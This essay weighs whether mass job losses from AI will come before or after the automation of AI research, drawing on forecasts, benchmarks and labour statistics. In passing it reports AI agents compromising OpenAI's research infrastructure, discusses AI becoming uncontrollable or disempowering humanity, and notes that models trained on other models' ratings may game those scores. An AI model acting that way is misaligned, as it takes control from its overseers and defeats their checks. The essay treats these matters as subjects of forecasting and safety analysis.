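# Whether mass job losses from AI would come before or after the automation of AI research

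## What the question asks and why the order matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put large numbers of people out of work. It could also take over the research that makes AI better, which is still done by a few thousand people at a handful of companies. Both processes have begun, and close observers disagree about which will reach an advanced stage first. The order matters mainly because of politics. People who lose their jobs can vote, strike and lobby, and governments that hear from enough of them may try to slow AI down. The effect of that pressure on AI development depends partly on whether humans are still doing the research when it arrives.

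### What AI research consists of

Improving an AI model takes a lot of expensive trial and error. A researcher has an idea, such as changing the data a model learns from, writes code to test it, runs the test on specialised chips, and judges whether the result justifies a bigger test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

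Some parts of AI research look easier to automate than others. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of AI company staff and outside experts, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) rank software and hardware engineering as easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, so there may be little data on the hardest tasks until shortly before AI can do the whole job. The hard tasks can also slow down the rest. If AI writes code in seconds but people still decide which experiments get the chips, the research is limited by how fast people make those decisions.

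### Degrees of research automation

The lowest level of automation is assistance. One researcher at the workshop said that AI could finish well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. This kind of help doesn't necessarily make research faster overall. The researcher Ajeya Cotra recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in an early randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, software developers who could use AI took longer over their tasks than those who could not.

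The next stage is a measurable research speed-up, meaning that AI capabilities improve some number of times faster than they did before AI contributed much to the work. At least one company, Anthropic, seems to have reached it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year, and that the speed-up was by then mostly due to AI.

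For the higher rungs, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks what would happen to a field's output if every person in it stopped work. In farming, output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what farmers produce, but they cannot plant a field by themselves. Let B be the pace of progress with people and AI together, A the pace with AI alone, and H the pace with people alone. Her three thresholds are then:

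- **Adequacy** (A > 0): AI makes some progress unaided, however slow and wasteful.
- **Parity** (A > H): removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people. People may still be much better at important parts of the work.
- **Supremacy** (A > B): removing the people would speed the field up. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace (A > 0.75B). She now places that point somewhat beyond parity.

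These thresholds don't measure speed-up. Machines could make a field a hundred times faster and still fall short of adequacy, as they do in farming. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI had not reached adequacy in AI research either. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, though, and pointed out that nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it. She roughly guessed that AI would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, since at parity AI would supply the equivalent of millions of researchers.

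She applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. Production covers the chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories, the power plants and everything else that AI systems physically need. She singles out these two fields because she expects them to set the pace for all the others. Better research yields AI that learns new skills from far less data, including the skills needed to run robots and mines, and automated production then lets AI build more of the hardware it runs on. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes the claim about production in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he holds that AI able to sustain itself without people may never arrive. His doubt mostly doesn't apply to the research milestones, because AI research happens on computers.

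### Degrees of job loss

Job loss also comes in degrees. The first is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) cites an Anthropic index in which programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers are among the most exposed, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders are hardly exposed.

Exposure to AI is a poor predictor of job losses. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the model's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. A job consists of many tasks, and an employer who automates half of them still needs someone to do the rest.

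The first losses may appear as weaker hiring. A firm that needs fewer junior staff can leave posts empty without dismissing anyone. Layoffs in particular occupations are easier to see. Mass displacement means enough lost work to raise national unemployment by several percentage points.

A forecast about one of these stages does not settle what happens at the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). How far that would move the national unemployment rate depends on how many of those people find other work, and Amodei would bet against new jobs fully making up the loss. The political effect may depend on the national rate. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that a real populist backlash will start only when unemployment rises by at least two points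 and the public blames AI. Its author calls the number arbitrary, but there is some reasoning behind it. On recent estimates, the US president's party loses about a point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024.

### Why "which comes first" has several answers

The answer changes with the stages one compares.

| Research automation | Job loss | Which comes first |
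|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up of about two at one company | AI raises national unemployment by two points | Research automation. METR measured the speed-up by October 2026; in May the job figures showed hardly any sign of AI losses. |
| Parity in AI research | High exposure of office work | Exposure. AI has already matched experts on a wide range of job tasks; in April Cotra put parity some years away. |
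| Parity in AI research | AI raises national unemployment by several points | Disputed. |
| Supremacy in AI production | AI raises national unemployment by several points | Very probably job loss. By then AI and robots would outdo people at almost any physical task with a measurable result. |

The serious disagreement is about whether parity in AI research or mass displacement would come first. Much of the confusion comes from people who switch stages without noticing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel of around ten people, mostly investors and technologists. About seven of them expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Then about eight said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them afterwards, they fell back on a much weaker idea of what AI would be able to do.

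One can coherently expect a long gap, however. Cotra (2026), *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect very capable AI soon, followed by a slow transformation of the physical world. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a more alarming gap, in which AI speeds up its own development "even before mass unemployment becomes possible".

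### What the order changes

Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that if mass displacement comes while people still do most AI research, it could unite labour movements across borders behind an international ban on frontier AI research. Unions would be the core of the coalition, but employers' organisations and small businesses might join if AI threatened them too. The job losses would have to come fast, because slow displacement gives governments time to ease discontent with small concessions and leaves each worker inclined to see losing a job as a personal failure to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI catastrophe might do best to let automation proceed quickly at first, a strategy they call ethically dubious.

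If AI research is automated before mass job losses occur, far fewer people will make the important decisions. Chan and colleagues warn that a company with radically fewer human researchers could leave choices about dangerous capabilities to a handful of individuals, with few checks inside or outside the company. The public might not know that anything had changed. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration in AI research could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the outside world. Staff might leak the news, but Cotra argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that rumours at San Francisco parties cannot move policy in Washington or Brussels the way official, undisputed information can. Mass layoffs would be visible to the public without a leak.

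Even then there might be some time to act. AI that excels at AI research could need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much else. Toner and colleagues point out that this would create a lag between automation inside the companies and large effects outside, giving governments time to act. But most people would still have their jobs during the lag, so something other than unemployment would have to create the pressure to act.

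One objection to relying on a labour backlash is that it would come too late, because companies face fewer barriers to building a dangerous model than to getting the whole economy to adopt one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models cost enormous sums and investors want to see profits along the way, so companies must keep selling products, and rapid automation may well arrive before the models threaten humanity. Their point about funding is reasonable, but it doesn't show that mass job losses would come first. Customers can pay a great deal for AI that makes their existing staff more productive, and that revenue would fund the research without putting many people out of work.

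### The alignment window

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend. A common plan is to use AI to help solve it. This plan depends on what Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. The alignment window is the time AI spends in that range.

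Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by default there might be about 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that nobody could control, which she does not think is enough time. She would spend as much of it as possible using AI to work on alignment and on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and less of it making AI more capable. The plan fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, or if the first automated researchers are good only at improving AI.

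Political pressure could lengthen the window by slowing capability research while alignment work continued, but earlier pressure is not always better. Carlsmith argues that if the world can manage only so much restraint, a pause inside the window is worth more than one before it, because AI can then do much of the safety work in the time gained. A pause after the window would mean dealing with systems already able to take over. On this view, a very early backlash over jobs might use up that restraint too soon. A similar worry appears in the line that heads a November 2026 podcast debate, Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Carlsmith is not certain that restraint runs out in this way. An early pause could build the institutions and habits that a later one would need, and he grants that people have good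 reason to distrust anyone who promises to slow down at the last moment.

Pressure could also shorten the window, or waste it. Angry voters would want protection at work, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* mostly lists demands of that kind: moratoria on AI in particular sectors, a worker veto over automation, and much heavier taxes. A rule against using AI in accountancy would not stop a company from using it to design the next model. Sterri and Skjelbred expect research to continue during a ban on deployment, until the ban breaks down and much stronger systems reach the public all at once. A broad ban on research might stop alignment research as well.

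Haste makes such mistakes more likely. Leicht describes political support building for a policy platform that does not yet exist in *AI & Jobs*, and fears in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that job losses will crowd safety out of the debate altogether. Rules written under that pressure could easily slow the use of AI without slowing its development.

### How each event affects the other

Automated research would speed up displacement because better models would reach employers sooner. Chan and colleagues note that people might lose work faster than they could retrain. A wide gap between the two events could therefore close quickly once research automation was well advanced.

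In the other direction, a backlash over jobs could delay the automation of research even if no law mentions research. AI companies need chips, electricity and permission to build, and Leicht expects politicians under pressure over jobs to find it easy to withdraw their help with energy supply, permits and investment. He thinks some parties might do so before job losses appear at scale, in which case fear of those losses could already slow AI research.

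## The case that AI research is automated first

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark estimates a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he says he came to this view reluctantly and from public information. His milestone implies at least adequacy, since the AI has to make progress unaided, but not necessarily parity, since it doesn't have to work as fast as a company's human researchers could.

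Clark makes no forecast of unemployment. Benjamin Todd compares the two events in the 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops. In the scenario he most wants people to prepare for, AI remains a long way from doing most jobs but becomes very good at coding and AI research. Daily life looks much the same, with little unemployment due to AI, while ten million digital researchers improve AI in a datacentre. Less than a year later, there are 300 million AI systems smarter than people. The claim is that AI research would be close to fully automated before mass job losses. Four arguments of unequal strength support it.

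### Training on work that a computer can score

AI companies improve their models at many tasks through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. After many rounds on many tasks, the model gets better at similar tasks, including ones it wasn't trained on. The model can learn this way without being shown the right answers, as long as its attempts can be scored cheaply and reliably. The method therefore works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests.

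A lot of AI research fits this description. One of Clark's examples is writing kernels, the code that tells a chip how to carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. A program can check that a new kernel gives the right answer and then time it. A faster kernel also lets the company run more experiments on the same chips, so training a model to write kernels directly helps its research.

Clark's evidence that models are getting good at this work comes mostly from benchmarks. He accepts that each has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them.

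| Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench, hardest tasks) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Making a small model's training run faster (Anthropic's test) | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

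A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training in the last row four times faster. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it has to improve small models with further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions made by professional researchers.

All these tasks have numbers because a computer can score them. Epoch AI warns in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. It contrasts adapting a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. Benchmarks cover the first kind of work much better than the second.

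Training a model to choose what to work on is especially hard. If a model proposes a change to how its successor learns, the change might help in a small test but do nothing at full scale, and a full-scale run is slow and very expensive. The company gets one score for one idea, long after the model proposed it, whereas a program can time a kernel in seconds. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, makes this point about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. He expects companies to attempt the training anyway, by scoring the whole process from idea to result.

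In the meantime, he thinks companies can speed up their researchers a great deal by automating the work that supports their ideas: writing code, launching experiments, looking for bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. Companies can score much of this work automatically. They can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it.

The pattern of use at OpenAI roughly fits this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of its researchers' AI agents by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. That share may understate how much the agents help with planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that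 would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic has tried to score judgement more directly. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*, a copy of Claude judged whether a human or an AI had suggested the better next step in a piece of work, and the AI's suggestion won a meaningful share of the time. Such scores are easy enough to produce that a model could be trained on them. But because each score is only a model's rating of an idea, the trained model might learn to propose ideas that other models rate highly, whether or not they are good.

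Clark argues that AI research needs less originality than people imagine. Occasionally someone has an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but most of the time researchers make a working system bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. Clark thinks that even a fairly uncreative AI could do this and so keep improving itself, though more slowly than one with new insights. If he is right about the mix of work, parity might not require much originality either, because it compares AI working alone with people working alone, and people who had to do all the engineering by hand would be slow too. However, chips are scarce, and an AI with poor taste would waste a lot of them on bad experiments.

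Clark says he does not expect full automation in 2027 because he doubts that AI is creative enough. In May, he could point to only modest signs of originality. Mathematicians had tried a Google model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, got 13 solutions, and thought one of them interesting. AI has improved a lot at mathematics since then, which should reduce the doubt somewhat. Some doubt remains because a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable way to check a research agenda. Clark says that if full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency.

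The training argument makes a large research speed-up likely but leaves some doubt about parity. It also applies to ordinary programming at least as well as to AI research, so by itself it doesn't show that AI research would be automated first.

### The developer as its own first customer

An AI company that wants to automate its own research can skip nearly all the steps a bank must take before AI can handle its loan applications. The bank has to wait for a suitable model, negotiate a contract, connect the model to decades-old software and satisfy its regulator. The AI company has its strongest models before anyone else does, and its staff can rebuild their own tools around them. Todd adds that AI research faces no regulatory barriers and is the work that people at AI companies understand best.

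AI companies also have the chips. Todd cites an estimate that OpenAI had enough computing power in 2025 to run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, then its leading model. He thinks probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI worldwide.

They use this computing power on a scale that few other employers would consider. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. The median American software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, or about $520 per weekday. An ordinary employer whose developers used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would therefore spend more on the AI than on their wages, while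 OpenAI pays only the cost of the computing.

Workers' willingness to automate their own jobs also affects which jobs are automated first. The short forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* argues that current AI needs a lot of data about any new field, and that the people who could supply it may stall for as long as possible if they fear for their jobs. AI developers, according to the post, accept that risk and automate whatever they can. The author had previously expected AI development to be the last job to go, because automating it would let AI automate everything else. The claim about developers' willingness is an impression rather than a finding, but it is plausible for people who own shares in the company that would benefit.

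Some direct evidence suggests that researchers adopt AI faster than other staff. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has grown faster than other teams' use. Both groups presumably have access to similar tools, which suggests that adoption depends on something about the work or the people, and not only on early access to good models.

However, widespread adoption of AI does not mean that research speeds up to the same degree. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and Fortune (2026) noted that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase. METR later measured a research speed-up at Anthropic of only about two times. OpenAI also expects the hardest tasks and limits on computing power to slow progress.

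Outsiders have also questioned the companies' motives. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of self-improvement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its report, so some suspicion was reasonable. METR's finding of a real speed-up makes it harder to dismiss the companies' claims as just marketing, though it doesn't show that the speed-up will continue until AI research no longer needs people.

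AI companies cannot always move as fast as they like, but restrictions on one dangerous model may delay the automation of research by less than they appear to. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. It added more restrictions in August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

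### What a company gains by automating itself

Paleka writes that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. He sees almost no point yet in automating anything else, except to raise capital or earn money.

The reasoning is that research gains compound. If a company needs twelve months to reach its next major advance, research tools that double its pace would get it there in six. That advance would improve everything the company sells, and the one after it would also take six months. A better customer service product would bring in little besides customer service revenue. The research gains could grow further if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, which is called the software feedback loop.

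If companies behave this way, AI would transform other jobs, such as teaching and writing novels, late and suddenly. Paleka expects a year or two in which the models on sale perform well below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are busy with other work. Early job losses would then be less likely to serve as a warning.

AI companies have openly said they want to automate AI research. OpenAI says it has met its September 2026 target for an automated research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark notes that a startup called Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to pursue the same goal.

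But the need to earn money gives AI companies a strong reason to use their chips for commercial work instead of research. Todd estimates that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could bring in $20, or even $200, if it did the work of a human knowledge worker. Once AI can do that work, using the chip for research means giving up that revenue. A company that ignored such a market would lose customers to its competitors and have trouble paying for its next datacentre. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' revenues had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so they have not neglected commercial work.

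AI companies' incentives favour automating research at first, but could shift towards automating other jobs before research reaches parity. Paleka limits his claim to the period before returns to further acceleration diminish. If a shortage of chips, rather than of researchers, is holding back experiments, another thousand automated researchers add little, and companies have more reason to rent them out to accountancy firms, for example.

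### Too few researchers to show in the statistics

Even if AI took over AI research completely, nobody would learn of it from the unemployment figures. The American numbers show why.

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official data, gives 6.9 million unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which consists of everyone who has a job or counts as unemployed. So:

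labour force ≈ 6.9 million ÷ 0.040 ≈ 172 million

Rounding makes this slightly too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the labor force at 170.7 million in October, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it fell by about 178,000 in November, which leaves roughly 170.5 million. With either figure, one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people.

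Suppose that AI companies employ 20,000 research staff in the United States, a generous figure chosen for illustration, and dismiss all of them. If none found other work and all kept looking, 20,000 more people would be unemployed in a labor force of 172 million, raising the unemployment rate by about 0.01 of a percentage point. The government publishes the rate to one decimal place, and a change of 0.1 takes about 170,000 people. The survey behind the rate is also too small to detect such a loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 before the survey can distinguish it from chance.

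This argument is arithmetically sound, but it mainly explains why research automation would be hard to see, and bears less directly on which would come first. To automate AI research, a few companies have to reorganise the work of several thousand people. Raising unemployment by even one point is a much bigger undertaking, whatever the technology can do, because AI has to put 1.7 million people out of work, across a huge number of employers, faster than they can find something else to do.

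### Programmers outside the AI companies

AI companies sell their coding tools to anyone, and Clark says that the vast majority of people he meets around Silicon Valley and at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. Programmers elsewhere could therefore lose work while AI research is still only partly automated. They could even lose it before AI researchers do, since a company that maintains payroll software needs little research taste. Young programmers would probably be affected first, through weaker hiring.

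The case for research being automated first is weak when the comparison is with displacement in one occupation. It is stronger when the comparison is with mass displacement, because even programmers are a small part of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in the United States in 2025. If they all lost their jobs and remained unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.0 percentage point, from 4% to 5%. Adding software testers brings the total to 1,905,400 people and the rise to 1.1 points. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* put the threshold for a serious populist backlash at a rise of two points, about twice what the loss of all these jobs would cause.

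The real effect would almost certainly be smaller. Some developers would find other jobs, and others would stop looking and no longer count as unemployed. If all 1.7 million stopped looking, the official rate would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points. Similarly, in November employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate still fell because people had left the labour force. The bureau in fact projects that the number of developers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of demand for AI software. A ten-year projection about programmers deserves little weight at the moment, but people may want more code if it becomes cheaper.

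Mass job losses would have to extend well beyond software, and the research-first view is weakest here because the abilities AI would need to take over research would also be useful in most offices. It would have to work for days without help, plan projects, manage other AI agents and judge messy results. Clark himself expects the same progress to produce companies that spend heavily on AI and employ few people. Models that match human researchers could therefore be able to do much other work as soon as they arrive, and whether mass job losses came before or after the automation of research would then depend on how quickly employers used them.

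An AI company's head start is decisive if the last stretch of research automation takes months, as in Todd's most dramatic scenario. But in an article that predates most of the progress of 2026, Todd also described a slower path he thought quite likely, in which AI stays useful but uneven for years and the feedback loop starts only sometime in the 2030s. Other employers would then have most of a decade to connect AI to their old software, satisfy their regulators and decide how many people they still need.

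## The case that broad job losses come first

In Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs across many industries before it can fully take over research and development (R&D). They give no unemployment figure, but they describe displacement large enough to reshape labour markets worldwide, which would count as mass displacement.

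The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers do a lot besides reasoning. They manage long projects, coordinate with other people, operate complicated software and often work with their hands.
2. AI that could do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs.
3. Ordinary work is worth far more in total than research.
4. Companies will therefore use AI mainly for ordinary work, and many people will lose their jobs before AI replaces researchers.

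### What researchers do all day

Erdil and Barnett think most of a scientist's job lies outside the abstract work of having ideas, analysing data, writing code and doing mathematics. Current models are good at this abstract work, so science can seem an obvious early candidate for automation when the rest of the job is left out.

They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked whether AI could do each one using only language, logic or mathematics. They guessed that it could do six, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. The six included only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, which they guessed AI could not do this way.

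They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed reasoning alone, complex computer use, or a person physically present. Again, much of the work needed more than reasoning.

The labels are rough. For example, advising health departments counted as pure reasoning, but conducting research to develop new methods did not. The general point doesn't depend on the exact count, though. To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to see a messy project through over a long period, and Erdil and Barnett think it would be able to do many jobs that are more routine before it could do that. Their examples of more common jobs are retail workers, estate agents and IT staff.

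### Where the money is

Erdil and Barnett then ask how much R&D is worth. They start from an official estimate that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public R&D added about as much again. Labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year over the period, so the share due to R&D was:

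(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21%

About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how accounted for much of the rest.

The United States also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. Economists measure an input's importance by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. It is about 0.6 for American labour, about five times Erdil and Barnett's figure for R&D. Such estimates may miss many of the benefits of research, so Erdil and Barnett also consider the generous assumption that R&D causes all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Even then, its elasticity would be only about 0.3, half that of labour.

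A company also has less reason to buy AI for research than the total benefit would suggest, because much of that benefit goes to other firms and the public. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will make more money from agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks than from models that reason like Nobel laureates.

The software feedback loop could make AI research an exception, but Erdil and Barnett doubt it would run for long on a fixed stock of chips.

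### What they expect the public to see

Erdil and Barnett predict several disruptive waves of automation before AI brings explosive economic growth or large gains in human lifespan. These waves would displace workers on a large scale, which would profoundly change public opinion. If they are right, AI will become a political problem well before it transforms the economy. They think it is a mistake to assume that public attitudes toward AI will stay the same until that transformation.

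This prediction is about explosive growth, however, and AI research could be fully automated long before that. If a shortage of chips limited what automated researchers could achieve, as Erdil and Barnett expect, AI could take over the research at a few companies without immediately causing a boom. The waves of job losses might then come after the automation of AI research but before explosive growth.

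They also think people should plan for AI to take over jobs over several years or even decades, which makes the political effect less certain. Sterri and Skjelbred's hope for an international labour movement depended on fast displacement. A series of sharp waves of job losses might be fast enough, but steady, gradual losses probably wouldn't be.

### AI research needs no wet laboratory

The table of medical scientists' tasks is a poor guide to AI research, because improving a language model doesn't require handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. AI could in principle do the whole job without a robot. AI research could therefore be one of the first jobs automated even if Erdil and Barnett's claim about R&D in general is correct.

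The rest of the skills argument still holds despite this reply. Like many office workers, an AI researcher has to plan months ahead, work with colleagues and use a lot of different software.

Critics of the essay also argue that AI research might suit AI better than other desk jobs do, partly because science tolerates mistakes. A researcher with one brilliant idea and twenty bad ones can have an excellent career, whereas a surgeon needs to get nearly every operation right. AI that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong might therefore be useful in research before anyone would trust it with a company's accounts. This argument only partly applies to AI research, because failed experiments use up scarce chips even though they harm nobody.

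Research also seems to reward raw ability more than most jobs do. A somewhat cleverer scientist may be many times more productive than an average one, while a somewhat cleverer receptionist is probably only a little better at the job. If models become superhuman at abstract reasoning but remain clumsy at everything else, research would benefit more than most occupations.

### Valuable to whom?

The economic argument has a similar weakness. It measures what automation would be worth to the whole economy, but AI companies decide what to automate based on what it is worth to them. AI researchers are very expensive to employ. If the first capable AI workers also cost a lot to run, companies would use them where human labour costs the most. One critic added that every researcher automating a narrow task could instead help build 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks.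 Paleka made much the same point about the race between AI companies. Governments might also put AI research, chip design and weapons ahead of ordinary consumer goods if they were competing for military power.

One of the essay's two authors answered some of these criticisms. He explained that "less value" meant that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour broadly, not that technological progress was unimportant. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside the laboratory, and AI could supply those too. He agreed that AI would eventually match or exceed people at almost everything.

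His answer supports the claim about value but doesn't show that broad job losses would come first. Even if ordinary labour were worth 20 times as much as research labour, a company could still automate its own research first because it saw that as the quickest way to automate everything else. The total wages paid for ordinary work matter more if the company needs revenue from automating that work to pay for its next chips.

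Erdil and Barnett also noted that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. A critic replied that the coding tools had only just become good. That reply looks stronger now that METR has measured a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling is much more than the marginal benefit that Erdil and Barnett saw in the historical record, though it is not an explosion.

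### GDPval: office tasks with clear instructions

The claim about skills is easier to test than the claim about value. If the skills needed for research are enough for most ordinary jobs, AI that is good at research should also do well at ordinary paid work. Several benchmarks now measure this.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in which people do most of their work on a computer, such as accountants, lawyers and editors. They come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and the people in them earn about $3 trillion a year in total. By comparison, if 10,000 researchers at the leading AI companies each earned $1 million, they would earn $10 billion in total, about 1/300 as much.

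Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with some files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or report. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer quote that meets international standards.

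To score a model, another expert in the same occupation compares its work with a human professional's, without labels, and picks the better one. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. It has risen quickly:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (by February 2026) | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI, which created the benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the company left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for OpenAI's previous model. But its version of the benchmark ranks models against each other and has no human baseline.

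GDPval's tasks aren't a fair sample of office jobs. If they were, most of the 44 occupations would already be in serious trouble. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's private software or communication between people. The model also receives everything it needs at the start, while real workers often have to find out what the task is. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a newer test of professional work, expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

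Brand and Burnham expect that even a perfect score would leave most of these professionals with a job, though a different one. They would spend less time writing reports and more time deciding what to delegate to AI and checking its work. Many programmers' jobs have already changed in this way.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

AI does far worse when the work comes from real clients and has to be finished to a professional standard. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and small web games. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was almost 29 hours. The median price was $200.

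The AI gets the client's brief and files and does the whole job. Three human evaluators then compare each result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so they tended to be the lower-paid ones. Many failures were basic. Agents submitted corrupted files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

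By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

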